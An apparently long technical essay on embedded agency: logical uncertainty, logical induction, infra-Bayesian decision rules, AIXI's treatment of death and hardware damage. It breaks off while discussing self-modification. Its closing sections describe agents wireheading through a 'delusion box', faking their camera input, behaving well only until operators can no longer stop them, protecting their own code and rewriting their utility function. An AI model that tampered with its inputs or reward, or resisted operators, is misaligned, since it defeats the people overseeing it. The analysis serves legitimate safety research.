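*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical uncertainty from logical uncertainty. An agent is empirically uncertain about how a coin landed if someone tossed it out of sight, because the agent can't work out the result just by thinking. If it doesn't know a digit of π, it is logically uncertain, since it could find the digit by thinking for long enough, and standard probability theory can't represent this second kind of uncertainty.

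Let φ be the statement "the hundredth odd bit is 1", and suppose it is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A coherent agent never gives a statement a lower probability than something that implies it:

$$P(1+1=2) \le P(\varphi)$$

The agent must therefore be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the agent must be certain of φ's negation, by the same argument. Either way, the agent cannot give φ probability 1/2, which seems sensible for anyone who can't compute the digit. The statistician I. J. Good noticed this difficulty in 1950.

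The usual defense of coherence is that someone could sell an incoherent agent a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Here, the bookmaker would have to know the digit to construct one. An agent immune to every Dutch book would never lose a bet to someone who has done more arithmetic, and no agent with limited time can achieve that.

### No true hypothesis is small enough to run

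A Bayesian agent could ignore the arithmetic and treat the bits as ordinary observations, but it would then need a grain of truth. Any hypothesis that is true of the whole sequence must produce the odd bits, so running it takes as long as the computation the agent can't finish. A hypothesis that needs less computation treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and the even bits as copies. It gives the first $N$ pairs a probability of $2^{-N}$, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, so it isn't a grain of truth.

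With π, the substitute does no harm, because the digits look like coin flips and the agent still predicts every even bit correctly. Other computations are less kind. Suppose the odd bits come from a program that returns one 0 in every ten outputs, at a place the agent can't work out. The agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses:

- A: the odd bits are fair coin flips, and each even bit copies the bit before it.
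- B: every bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

A is right about the even bits and B is wrong. After 100 pairs, 90 of them ones and 10 of them zeros, the two hypotheses have given the observed bits the probabilities

$$\text{A: } 0.5^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31} \qquad \text{B: } 0.9^{180} \times 0.1^{20} \approx 6 \times 10^{-29}$$

B is now about 74 times as likely as A, and this ratio keeps growing. The agent comes to expect a 1 with probability close to 0.9 even when the previous bit was a 0, so it mispredicts one even bit in ten forever. It gets these easy bits wrong because it has no good hypothesis about the odd bits, which are hard to predict.

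Vanessa Kosoy describes this kind of failure in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The agent could add a third hypothesis that is roughly right about both halves, but the enlarged class could then fail on a different program. In an earlier AXRP interview (2021), Kosoy attributed the problem to a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. A Bayesian agent can use only hypotheses it can run, so it gives probability 1 to the claim that one of them is true.

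*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) sorts the existing proposals into two groups by whether they assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction belongs to the first group. Garrabrant and his co-authors treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 1/2.

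Each day, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day $n$, for example, the list $D_n$ might contain everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters. The agent publishes a price for every statement and must buy or sell at that price. The traders are programs whose orders depend on the day and on the prices so far.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 by then, which is the most it could have lost. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

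The general definition looks at everything a trader's holdings might be worth. Let $W$ be a way of assigning truth or falsehood to all statements that agrees with $D_n$ and respects "and", "or" and "not". Let $W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n)$ be the value under $W$ of all the trader's purchases and sales up to day $n$, including the cash it paid or received. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\{\,W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ agrees with } D_n\,\}$$

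has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a finite amount and can make an unlimited profit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it. This weakens the ban on Dutch books so that it covers only bookmakers with limited computing power.

The main theorem is that, for every deductive process, some program computes prices that satisfy the criterion. The proof builds such a program using the fact that, for any single trader, there are prices at which it chooses not to trade. The program combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader does not trade.

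The first step requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. A statement can be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy this statement at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would stop it from trading. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The reflective oracle avoided a similar contradiction by randomizing.

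### What a logical inductor learns about the bits

The market's good properties all follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could exploit a market that lacked them. First, every price converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. Second, the prices are coherent in the limit. Theorems end up at $1, refutable statements end up at $0, and if A and B can't both be true, the price of "A or B" ends up equal to the sum of their prices.

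A program that simply waited for proofs could also give every theorem probability 1 in the end. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns in advance of the proofs. Suppose nobody has told the agent that the even bits are copies. Two programs, written quite differently, produce the odd and the even bits, and they always agree. For each $n$, let $\varphi_n$ be "bits $2n-1$ and $2n$ are equal". Each $\varphi_n$ is easy to write down, but proving it may require running both programs for about $2^n$ steps. The theorem on timely learning guarantees that

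$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to 1$$

so the agent becomes confident of $\varphi_n$ by day $n$, long before the proof arrives. Otherwise, a trader could wait until the price of some $\varphi_n$ fell below 99 cents, buy a share, hold it until the proof appeared, and then look for the next one. It would make at least a cent each time and never risk more than a dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas, which often came without proofs. Once Hardy had confirmed enough of the formulas, he had good reason to believe the next one before checking it.

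The theorem that applies to the odd bits is about statements that look random to the market, meaning that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence that is true more or less often than the rest. If such statements are true with frequency $p$, their prices on day $n$ converge to $p$. So if the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the agent gives each distant odd bit a probability close to 1/2. If the odd bits come from the program that returns 0 one time in ten, and the positions of the zeros look random in this sense, the agent gives each distant odd bit a probability close to 0.9 of being 1. It also learns that the even bits are copies, so it avoids the Bayesian agent's mistake.

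The theorem doesn't apply if the frequency never settles. Suppose the odd bits come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single hard computation determines every bit in a cluster. An agent that can't run these computations should give each bit a probability of 1/2. But if the cluster of a billion turns out to be all ones, at least 90% of the odd bits so far were ones, and the agent's record looks bad although it made no mistake. In such cases, Garrabrant and his co-authors prove only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again.

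A logical inductor may also never become certain of the general rule. If Peano arithmetic can prove each $\varphi_n$ but not "the two programs always agree", the probability the inductor assigns to the general statement stays below some bound less than $1$, however many cases the agent has seen. This limitation comes from requiring beliefs to be computable. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can converge to beliefs that are weakly coherent, avoid certainty without proof, and become certain of a generalization given all its instances. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find the same tension more widely. Several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements yield values that no formula of arithmetic can define, so no program can compute them.

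### The cost of the market

The guarantees concern the long run. "Converges to 1" puts no limit on how many days the agent needs before its probabilities are reliable, so they may not be reliable by the time someone needs to know the hundredth odd bit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation the agent needs for a given task.

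The running time is also enormous. Wyeth observes that the best current proposals of this kind outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time themselves. A designer can restrict the traders to a smaller class, such as those that run in time proportional to $n^2$. The market then runs faster but misses more patterns.

Finally, a logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) lists among the inductor's drawbacks that it doesn't select which questions to work on. It spreads its computation over all of mathematics, even when the agent needs only one digit.

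### Learning which promises to believe

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choice. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never needs to know what reward the other options would have given.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. A hypothesis here is not a description of the world. It is a rule that names an option and a reward for each decision, and Oesterheld and his co-authors call these its recommendation and its promise. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

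1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent has to follow its recommendation from time to time and add up the actual rewards minus the promised ones. At the times when the agent rejects the hypothesis, this total must fall without limit.

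Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a ticket that pays 1 if the next odd bit is 1 and a known sum $x$. Standard decision theory requires the agent to compute the bit and choose accordingly. If $x$ is 0.6 and the agent can't compute the bit, it should take the 0.6, and the two conditions explain why.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises $x$. The payment is always $x$, so the agent can't reject this hypothesis forever, and its estimates must eventually be at least $x$. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the digits look random, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't reject this hypothesis forever either. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the limit the agent's estimates must be at least the larger of $x$ and 1/2. By the first condition, its average rewards must match those estimates.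 Since the agent can't guess the digits, it must take the ticket when $x$ is below 1/2 and the sure payment when $x$ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The theory also handles decisions that refer to the agent itself. In one example, the first option gives a reward of 1/2, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same decision and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts and chose the better option would contradict itself. If it knew it would take the first option, it would know the second was worth 1 and take that instead. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option. The second gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so any hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises more than 1/2 fails its tests.

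A program with limited computing power can meet both conditions, but the agent learns to maximize only its immediate reward and ignores how its choices affect later decisions. It must also keep testing hypotheses that predict more reward than it expects, so traps are as dangerous for it as for any exploring agent. When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle into any pattern of play that gives each at least the reward it could guarantee itself, so the theory doesn't determine whether they cooperate.

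### Leaving the odd bits open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, belongs to Wyeth's second group. The agent's hypothesis is that each even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits may be anything, so the agent doesn't have to give the odd bits any particular probability. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which every even bit is certain to be a copy. The true sequence belongs to this set. The agent can't compute that sequence, but it only has to work with the rule for the even bits.

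Such a set is a credal set, a term from Isaac Levi. It must be closed and convex, which means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, states the rule for choosing with a credal set $\kappa$:

$$\underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \min_{\nu \in \kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[r(a,b)]$$

Here $r(a,b)$ is the reward for act $a$ if the state of the world is $b$. The agent finds each act's lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set, then chooses the act for which this value is highest.

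Suppose the agent may bet $1 at even odds on each bit, or pass. A bet that the next odd-numbered bit is 1 loses $1 in the worst case, so the agent passes. A bet that the next even-numbered bit copies the odd-numbered bit before it wins for certain. The agent therefore earns $1 from every pair of bits, whatever computation produces the odd-numbered ones.

The rule also explains a pattern in human choices known as the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would pay more for a bet on the first urn than for the same bet on the second, whichever color they bet on. No Bayesian prior fits these preferences, because the chances of red and black in the second urn must add up to 1. But if someone thinks the chance of red in the second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet that pays $100 on either color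 is worth $40 in the worst case, while the same bet on the first urn is worth $50.

Averaging over the set would turn it back into a single distribution and bring back the Bayesian agent's problem. If the agent keeps the set instead, it can guarantee itself at least the worst-case value as long as the true world is in the set.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An infra-Bayesian agent can also give prior weights to several credal sets, and it then has to learn which set is right. The obvious method, updating every distribution in every set by Bayes' rule, can make the agent abandon its own best plan.

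Suppose a lamp may light up, and the agent may then bet $1 at even odds that the next bit is 1. Its credal set contains two distributions and their mixtures. Under the first, the lamp lights up half the time and the next bit is then always 1. If the lamp stays dark, the agent gets nothing. Under the second, the lamp lights up 1% of the time and the next bit is then always 0. If the lamp stays dark, the agent gets $1. Before it sees the lamp, the two plans are worth:

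| | First distribution | Second distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet if the lamp lights up | $0.50 | $0.98 | $0.50 |
| Never bet | $0 | $0.99 | $0 |

The agent should plan to bet. But if it updates each distribution separately when the lamp lights up, betting has a worst case of −$1, and the agent changes its mind.

Kosoy and Appel prevent this by scaling down each distribution by the probability it gave to what the agent has observed, and keeping with it a constant equal to the reward the agent expected from everything it has now ruled out. For the second distribution, the scale is 0.01 and the constant is $0.99, so betting is worth 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 = $0.98. The agent recovers the values in the table and makes the bet. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had earlier described an equivalent rule.

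The same bookkeeping reduces the scale of the misleading hypothesis B, under which every bit is 1 with probability 0.9, to about $6 \times 10^{-29}$ after 100 pairs. The copying hypothesis still contains distributions that gave the observed bits probability 1, because it allows the odd bits to be anything. Hypothesis B therefore has almost no influence on what the agent does next, and the agent bets on the copy even after a 0.

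### How fast the agent learns

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that no manageable set of exact hypotheses could include the physical world, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. In their example of a household robot, fixed probabilities can describe quite well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but only sets of distributions can describe what people will do.

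To measure learning, they compare the agent with one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Suppose that the true hypothesis guarantees at most $V^*$ per round to an agent that knows it. If the learning agent receives rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ over $T$ rounds, its regret is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

For several classes of hypotheses, the regret grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. If it were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the agent's average shortfall per round would be 0.1 over the first 100 rounds and 0.01 over the first 10,000.

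Kosoy's example is a program that sets a city's traffic lights every day. The residents make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but whether they drive to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The program can learn the total and treat the split as unpredictable. Its regret, measured against the fixed setting that does best under the drivers' worst possible behavior, then grows about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of days.

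Until recently, these results ignored the agent's computing time, a serious gap in a theory for agents that can't compute everything. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for one class of problems, in which the average outcomes obey unknown linear equations. A simple version of the learner starts with a small guess about which average outcomes each act allows. It chooses the act with the best worst case under this guess and repeats it for a while. If the observed average lies outside the guess, the learner enlarges the guess.

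Because the guess covers too few outcomes, it makes each act look better than it is. Either the chosen act does about as well as expected, or the learner discovers an outcome the guess left out. The learner may never discover possible outcomes that don't occur, but it doesn't need to. The simple version has regret of about $T^{2/3}$, and the full version has regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, which is nearly the best possible.

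Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would lead to fast algorithms for many other hard problems. Infra-Bayesianism removes the need to compute the odd bits, but finding the best worst case can itself be hard to compute.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

People don't usually plan for the worst case. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds whatever they do, but planning around this would be absurd.

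An infra-Bayesian agent need not do so, because it has a prior over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. Suppose it gives weight 0.95 to the hypothesis that even bits are copies, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything may happen. Under the second hypothesis, every bet has the same worst case, so it doesn't affect which bet is best. Other hypotheses can limit the chance of a stroke. However, a vague hypothesis can still influence the agent if some acts have a slightly better worst case under it.

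A more serious concern is that regret measures the agent against what the true hypothesis guarantees, not what the agent could have earned. Suppose the odd bits come from the program that returns 0 one time in ten. An agent whose only hypothesis is the copying rule never bets on the odd bits and has no regret, although it could have won $8 from every ten of them by always betting on 1.

Appel and Kosoy partly answer this. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them earns at least about as much as the most favorable true one guarantees. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that every block of ten odd bits contains nine ones, it learns to collect the $8. Its caution therefore depends on how many regularities its hypotheses include. A Bayesian agent also needs good hypotheses, but a missing one can ruin its predictions about everything else.

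The agent can also miss a guaranteed profit if it considers each act separately. Suppose someone offers it the bet on red and the bet on black from the second urn, at $45 each. Each is worth only $40 in the worst case, so the agent refuses both. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance buys both, because together they cost $90 and pay $100 whichever color is drawn.

### Predictors as unfinished computations

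The agent also can't run the computation of a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, because that computation includes the agent's own. Infra-Bayesianism treats the prediction like the odd bits. The hypothesis allows either prediction but assigns an unlimited reward to any case in which the predictor is wrong, so the worst case is always one in which she is right. The worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

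Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* treats several versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging in this way, for agents that meet the same problem repeatedly. The method needs no logical counterfactuals, so it avoids the main difficulty with FDT. But its general guarantee requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that its policy makes impossible. The agent's prior must also include a hypothesis that connects the prediction to its policy. The method therefore only partly closes the gap left by the third assumption.

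### How much of expected utility remains

Logical induction keeps probabilities for every statement. An agent could use them in the ordinary expected utility rule, but the probabilities are fully coherent only in the limit, and the theory doesn't settle which decision rule to use. Bounded inductive rationality keeps the link between estimates and average rewards but not probabilities over worlds. Infra-Bayesianism keeps utilities and expectations, and it reduces to ordinary expected utility when every credal set contains a single distribution. In general, though, its expectations are not additive. The bets on red and black are worth $40 each but $100 together, whereas under a single distribution the expected value of both bets would be the sum of their separate expected values.

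Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism the more promising approach, but he notes that it is more like a search for algorithms with good guarantees than a definition of ideal reasoning. It also treats logical uncertainty less directly. In the 2022 interview, Kosoy suggested giving the agent a computer to experiment with, so that it learns about computations the same way it learns about anything else. Infra-Bayesian physicalism started from this idea.

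Assumption 6 survives with either of two repairs. An agent that can't finish its computations can have beliefs that no efficient trader exploits, but these beliefs become reliable only in the limit and take an enormous amount of computation. Alternatively, the agent can leave the results of its computations open and still secure a guaranteed reward, but the guarantee is only what it can get in the worst case. Neither repair determines how long the agent should think before it acts.

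## When the world can alter the agent: the radioactive room and the delusion box

The seventh Cartesian assumption is that nothing in the world can interfere with the agent's program, inputs or score. Someone playing a video game can rely on this, because nothing in the game can operate on the player's brain. But an embedded agent runs on hardware that heat, radiation or a falling object can damage. Its sensors and reward record are also physical, so the agent may even be able to tamper with them itself.

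### The anvil

Critics of AIXI have long argued that if someone put it in a robot, it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. In some of AIXI's hypotheses the anvil crushes the robot's body, but none can describe an anvil that stops AIXI from choosing, because AIXI's formula still picks the best act for every later step. AIXI can't learn from experience that an anvil would stop it either, because the first one would destroy it.

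Marcus Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. For much of history, people believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, but they still mostly avoided physical dangers.

Unlike AIXI, most people feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly. Engineers could give AIXI similar protection by lowering its reward whenever the robot's body is at risk. AIXI would only need to learn which events come before low rewards, not what a body is. This makes Hutter's reply plausible for ordinary injuries, but AIXI wouldn't learn from the reward signal that damage might change how it chooses.

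### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses do allow for one kind of ending, because some of its programs stop printing. After history $h$ and act $a$, this leaves a missing probability of

$$L(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \xi(e \mid h, a)$$

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, since an agent that receives no more percepts takes no more acts. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state where the reward is zero forever. The zero arises because the agent's expected reward counts only the percepts that arrive, so no designer has to choose it.

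The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. Death is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that in the first case, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death, provided some other act is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks death. This is odd because adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does.

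Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example. Act 1 always pays 1. Act 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the payment. The reward at step $t$ counts with weight $2^{-t}$. The two constant policies are worth

$$\text{always act 1: } \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 1 = 1 \qquad\quad \text{always act 2: } \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

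so the safe policy is better. Now subtract 3 from every reward. The safe policy is worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent prefers the danger.

Martin and colleagues suggest that a designer could use this as a safety device by building an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so. They accept that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk.

AIXI also wrongly treats its own survival as evidence of safety. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that a room is safe and that each visit has a 10% chance of killing it. After 20 visits, the weight of the second hypothesis has fallen to about 11%, and after 50 to about 0.5%. Only the agent's death could provide evidence for the second hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Under mild conditions, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows converges to zero, however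 dangerous that path is. It can still be cautious about actions it hasn't taken. If it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence against the hypothesis that jumping would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops printing may have run out of predictions. On this view, the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next, and they propose using the worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent does. In the example, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step, so the dangerous policy is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it to the safe one. The zero point of the rewards no longer matters, because subtracting 3 from every reward also subtracts 3 from the worst case. But the agent also loses its reason to avoid act 2, which is bad if the interaction really does end.

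A designer can avoid both problems by stating how good or bad it is for each possible history to stop. Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI can maximize a utility function of this kind if events in the distant future have little effect on the function's value. It is unclear whether AIXI would expect a crushed processor to end its percepts.

### Heat and radiation

Damage can also leave the agent running but change what it does. Soares's Heating Up game was an early attempt to describe this sort of problem. In the game, an agent's own computation can destroy the prizes it is after. Soares points out that whether a clever agent could win all the prizes without overheating depends on its hardware.

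In a two-player version, a robot and its partner each get 2 if both cooperate. The robot can run a long computation to find a way to exploit its partner, which would give it 3 and the partner nothing. But the partner can detect heat and refuses to cooperate if the robot warms up, in which case each gets 1. The robot should therefore stay cool and cooperate. An approximation of AIXI that runs through a vast number of programs at every step heats up whatever it decides.

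Wyeth doesn't think Heating Up is a very good example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations it runs, it will learn which ones come before a loss of prizes. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair to it, though with some experience it can still predict that it will overheat. He suggests a harder version, in which the heat makes the hardware take actions the agent didn't choose.

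Samuel Alexander proposed a simpler case, a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its circuits and scrambles its acts. Suppose that cleaning such a room is worth 10 and opening a valve there costs 100. The robot always chooses to clean, but on one visit in five the radiation makes it open the valve. The average value of a visit is

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$$

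so the robot should stay out. AIXI goes in every time. After many visits, it knows that cleaning brings 10 and that opening the valve costs 100, and it is right about both. To work out what a visit is worth, it assumes that it will perform the best act once it is inside, so it arrives at 10.

AIXI's record includes the times it opened the valve, but its hypotheses predict only percepts, so it can't use the record to predict what it will do next. It treats those past acts as if someone else had chosen them and it had only now taken control. Levi claimed that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wyeth observes that this is true of AIXI.

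### Recomputing one's past acts

Hutter and Wyeth disagreed about the anvil until they noticed that they had different ideas of how AIXI should continue after an act it wouldn't have chosen. This led them to a variant that Wyeth calls "hardened" AIXI. It ignores its record of past acts and uses the percepts $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ to recompute what it would have chosen at each step:

$$\hat{a}_t = \pi(\hat{a}_1 e_1 \ldots \hat{a}_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

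Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. In the radioactive room, the recomputed act is always "clean". The agent sees that choosing to clean brings 10 on four visits out of five and −100 on the fifth. A program can describe such a room, so the agent learns that a visit is worth −12 on average and stays out.

The same method works for any computable process that scrambles the agent's actions. Hardened AIXI with such a fault receives each sequence of percepts with exactly the same probability as an undamaged AIXI would in a world where the scrambling was part of the environment. It therefore copes with the fault as well as an undamaged AIXI would cope with that world.

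Engineers could also help hardened AIXI learn to avoid anvils by interfering with its processor in small, reversible ways before giving the robot strong arms. The agent would learn that physical events in the processor change the results of its choices. It could then infer that crushing the processor would change those results permanently.

It still couldn't represent the fact that the processor produces its choices. Recomputing past choices is also harder for a real program, which can only approximate AIXI. As the program gets more computing power, its recomputed choices may differ from the ones it made earlier, and it may mistake the earlier ones for scrambled acts. It might then conclude that more computing power protects it from radiation.

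The method also depends on an accurate memory of percepts, and the world can alter that too. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, show that when the environment can modify an agent's memory, only random behavior is optimal in some cases. Similarly, in the standard absent-minded driver problem, the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, and his best plan is to randomize.

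### Planning one step ahead

Wyeth's other proposal is an agent that predicts its own acts. Like joint AIXI, it has a single prior $\xi$ over acts and percepts, and it uses a reflective oracle so that its hypotheses include agents like itself. It chooses only its present act:

$$a_t \in \underset{a}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h, a\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the weight that the agent gives to that step. This is a one-step form of EDT. The agent treats its own later acts as events to predict, along with everything else that happens later. If it has opened the valve on one visit in five, it expects to do so again, values a visit at −12, and stays out. It doesn't need to recompute anything.

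The agent also copes with ordinary noise, taking the best act given the risk that a fault will occasionally replace it with another at random. It does worse if the wires are crossed, so that "left" always makes the robot go right and vice versa. Hardened AIXI learns to choose "left" when it wants to go right, but Wyeth's agent chooses "right" and goes left. Wyeth finds this acceptable because he thinks a decision theory should identify the act the agent wants to perform, assuming it has control.

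A case called "sink or swim" shows a drawback of predicting one's own acts. An agent on an island wants to reach another island nearby. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Reaching the other island is worth 10, drowning is worth −100, and staying put is worth 0. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

The one-step agent has never been in the water, so it has to predict what it would do there. If it gives swimming a probability of 0.8, jumping is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it stays where it is. It would jump only if that probability were above about 0.91. The calculation is the same as for the radioactive room, where the agent's prediction is accurate. Its prediction about the water is false, because once in the water it would compare 10 with −100 and swim. It never finds this out because it never jumps.

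| | Radioactive room | Sink or swim |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Goes in, and loses 12 on average | Jumps and swims |
| Hardened AIXI | Stays out | Jumps and swims |
| One-step agent | Stays out | Stays on the island unless it is confident that it would swim |

Hardened AIXI does well in both cases because it plans all its future choices and treats faults as part of the world. But it doesn't learn about the world from its own choices, so it can't reason about copies of itself as the one-step agent can.

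Wyeth hoped to show that a one-step agent does well if it trusts itself enough. His July 2025 theorem stated that an agent's policy in a deterministic environment is nearly optimal if the agent is nearly certain what the environment is and that it will keep choosing by its own rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts it is true as stated. The proof assumed that the agent correctly values acts it doesn't take, but the agent may undervalue them.

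Sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it follows its own rule, and the rule keeps it on the island. The rule excludes jumping, so conditional on a jump, all the probability moves to the remaining 0.1% of its beliefs, and those may predict that it sinks. The agent that feared cosmic rays in the five-and-ten problem made the same mistake. Wyeth thinks that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might rescue the theorem.

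The convergence proof for Self-AIXI avoids the problem only because of its condition about histories that the agent's policy never produces. Here, that condition amounts to assuming the agent already knows it would swim.

### The delusion box

Radiation damages an agent by accident, but an agent may also have a motive to interfere with its own inputs. Soares imagines an agent that is rewarded whenever its camera shows smiling human faces. If it were capable enough, it could put a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens and make sure it stays there. Its operators could penalize it whenever they caught it trying, but then it would have reason to behave well only until they could no longer stop it.

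Search programs already find shortcuts that nobody intended. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary program was given the task of designing an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this kind of shortcut with a "delusion box". The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary act to the world and a small program $d$ to the box. If the world sends the observation $o'$, the agent receives

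$$o = d(o')$$

At first, the box passes observations on unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four agents that differ in what they maximize:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by observations, as soon as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
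| Prediction-seeking | How many observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses about the world it can rule out | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be its probability that there is one, and let $\bar{r}$ be its average reward without it if there is. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar{r} + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

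$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If the agent earns 0.5 on average by honest work, a probability of 2/3 is enough. Exploring the world can make it more confident than that.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains most from observations it can't predict. The delusion box runs a program the agent wrote, which can't teach it much about the world, so the agent has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for general AI. But most designers want an agent to do a particular job, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) looks for a remedy that would work for other goals too. Hibbard also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

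Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent can get full reward from the box for as long as its code is intact, so it only has to protect that code. They argue that, in a simplified setting, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still observe the world while it collects its false reward, but the prediction-seeking agent has to replace its observations with predictable ones, so it can no longer see threats coming.

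### Rewriting the goal

An agent might also change its own utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is the reward it gets for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

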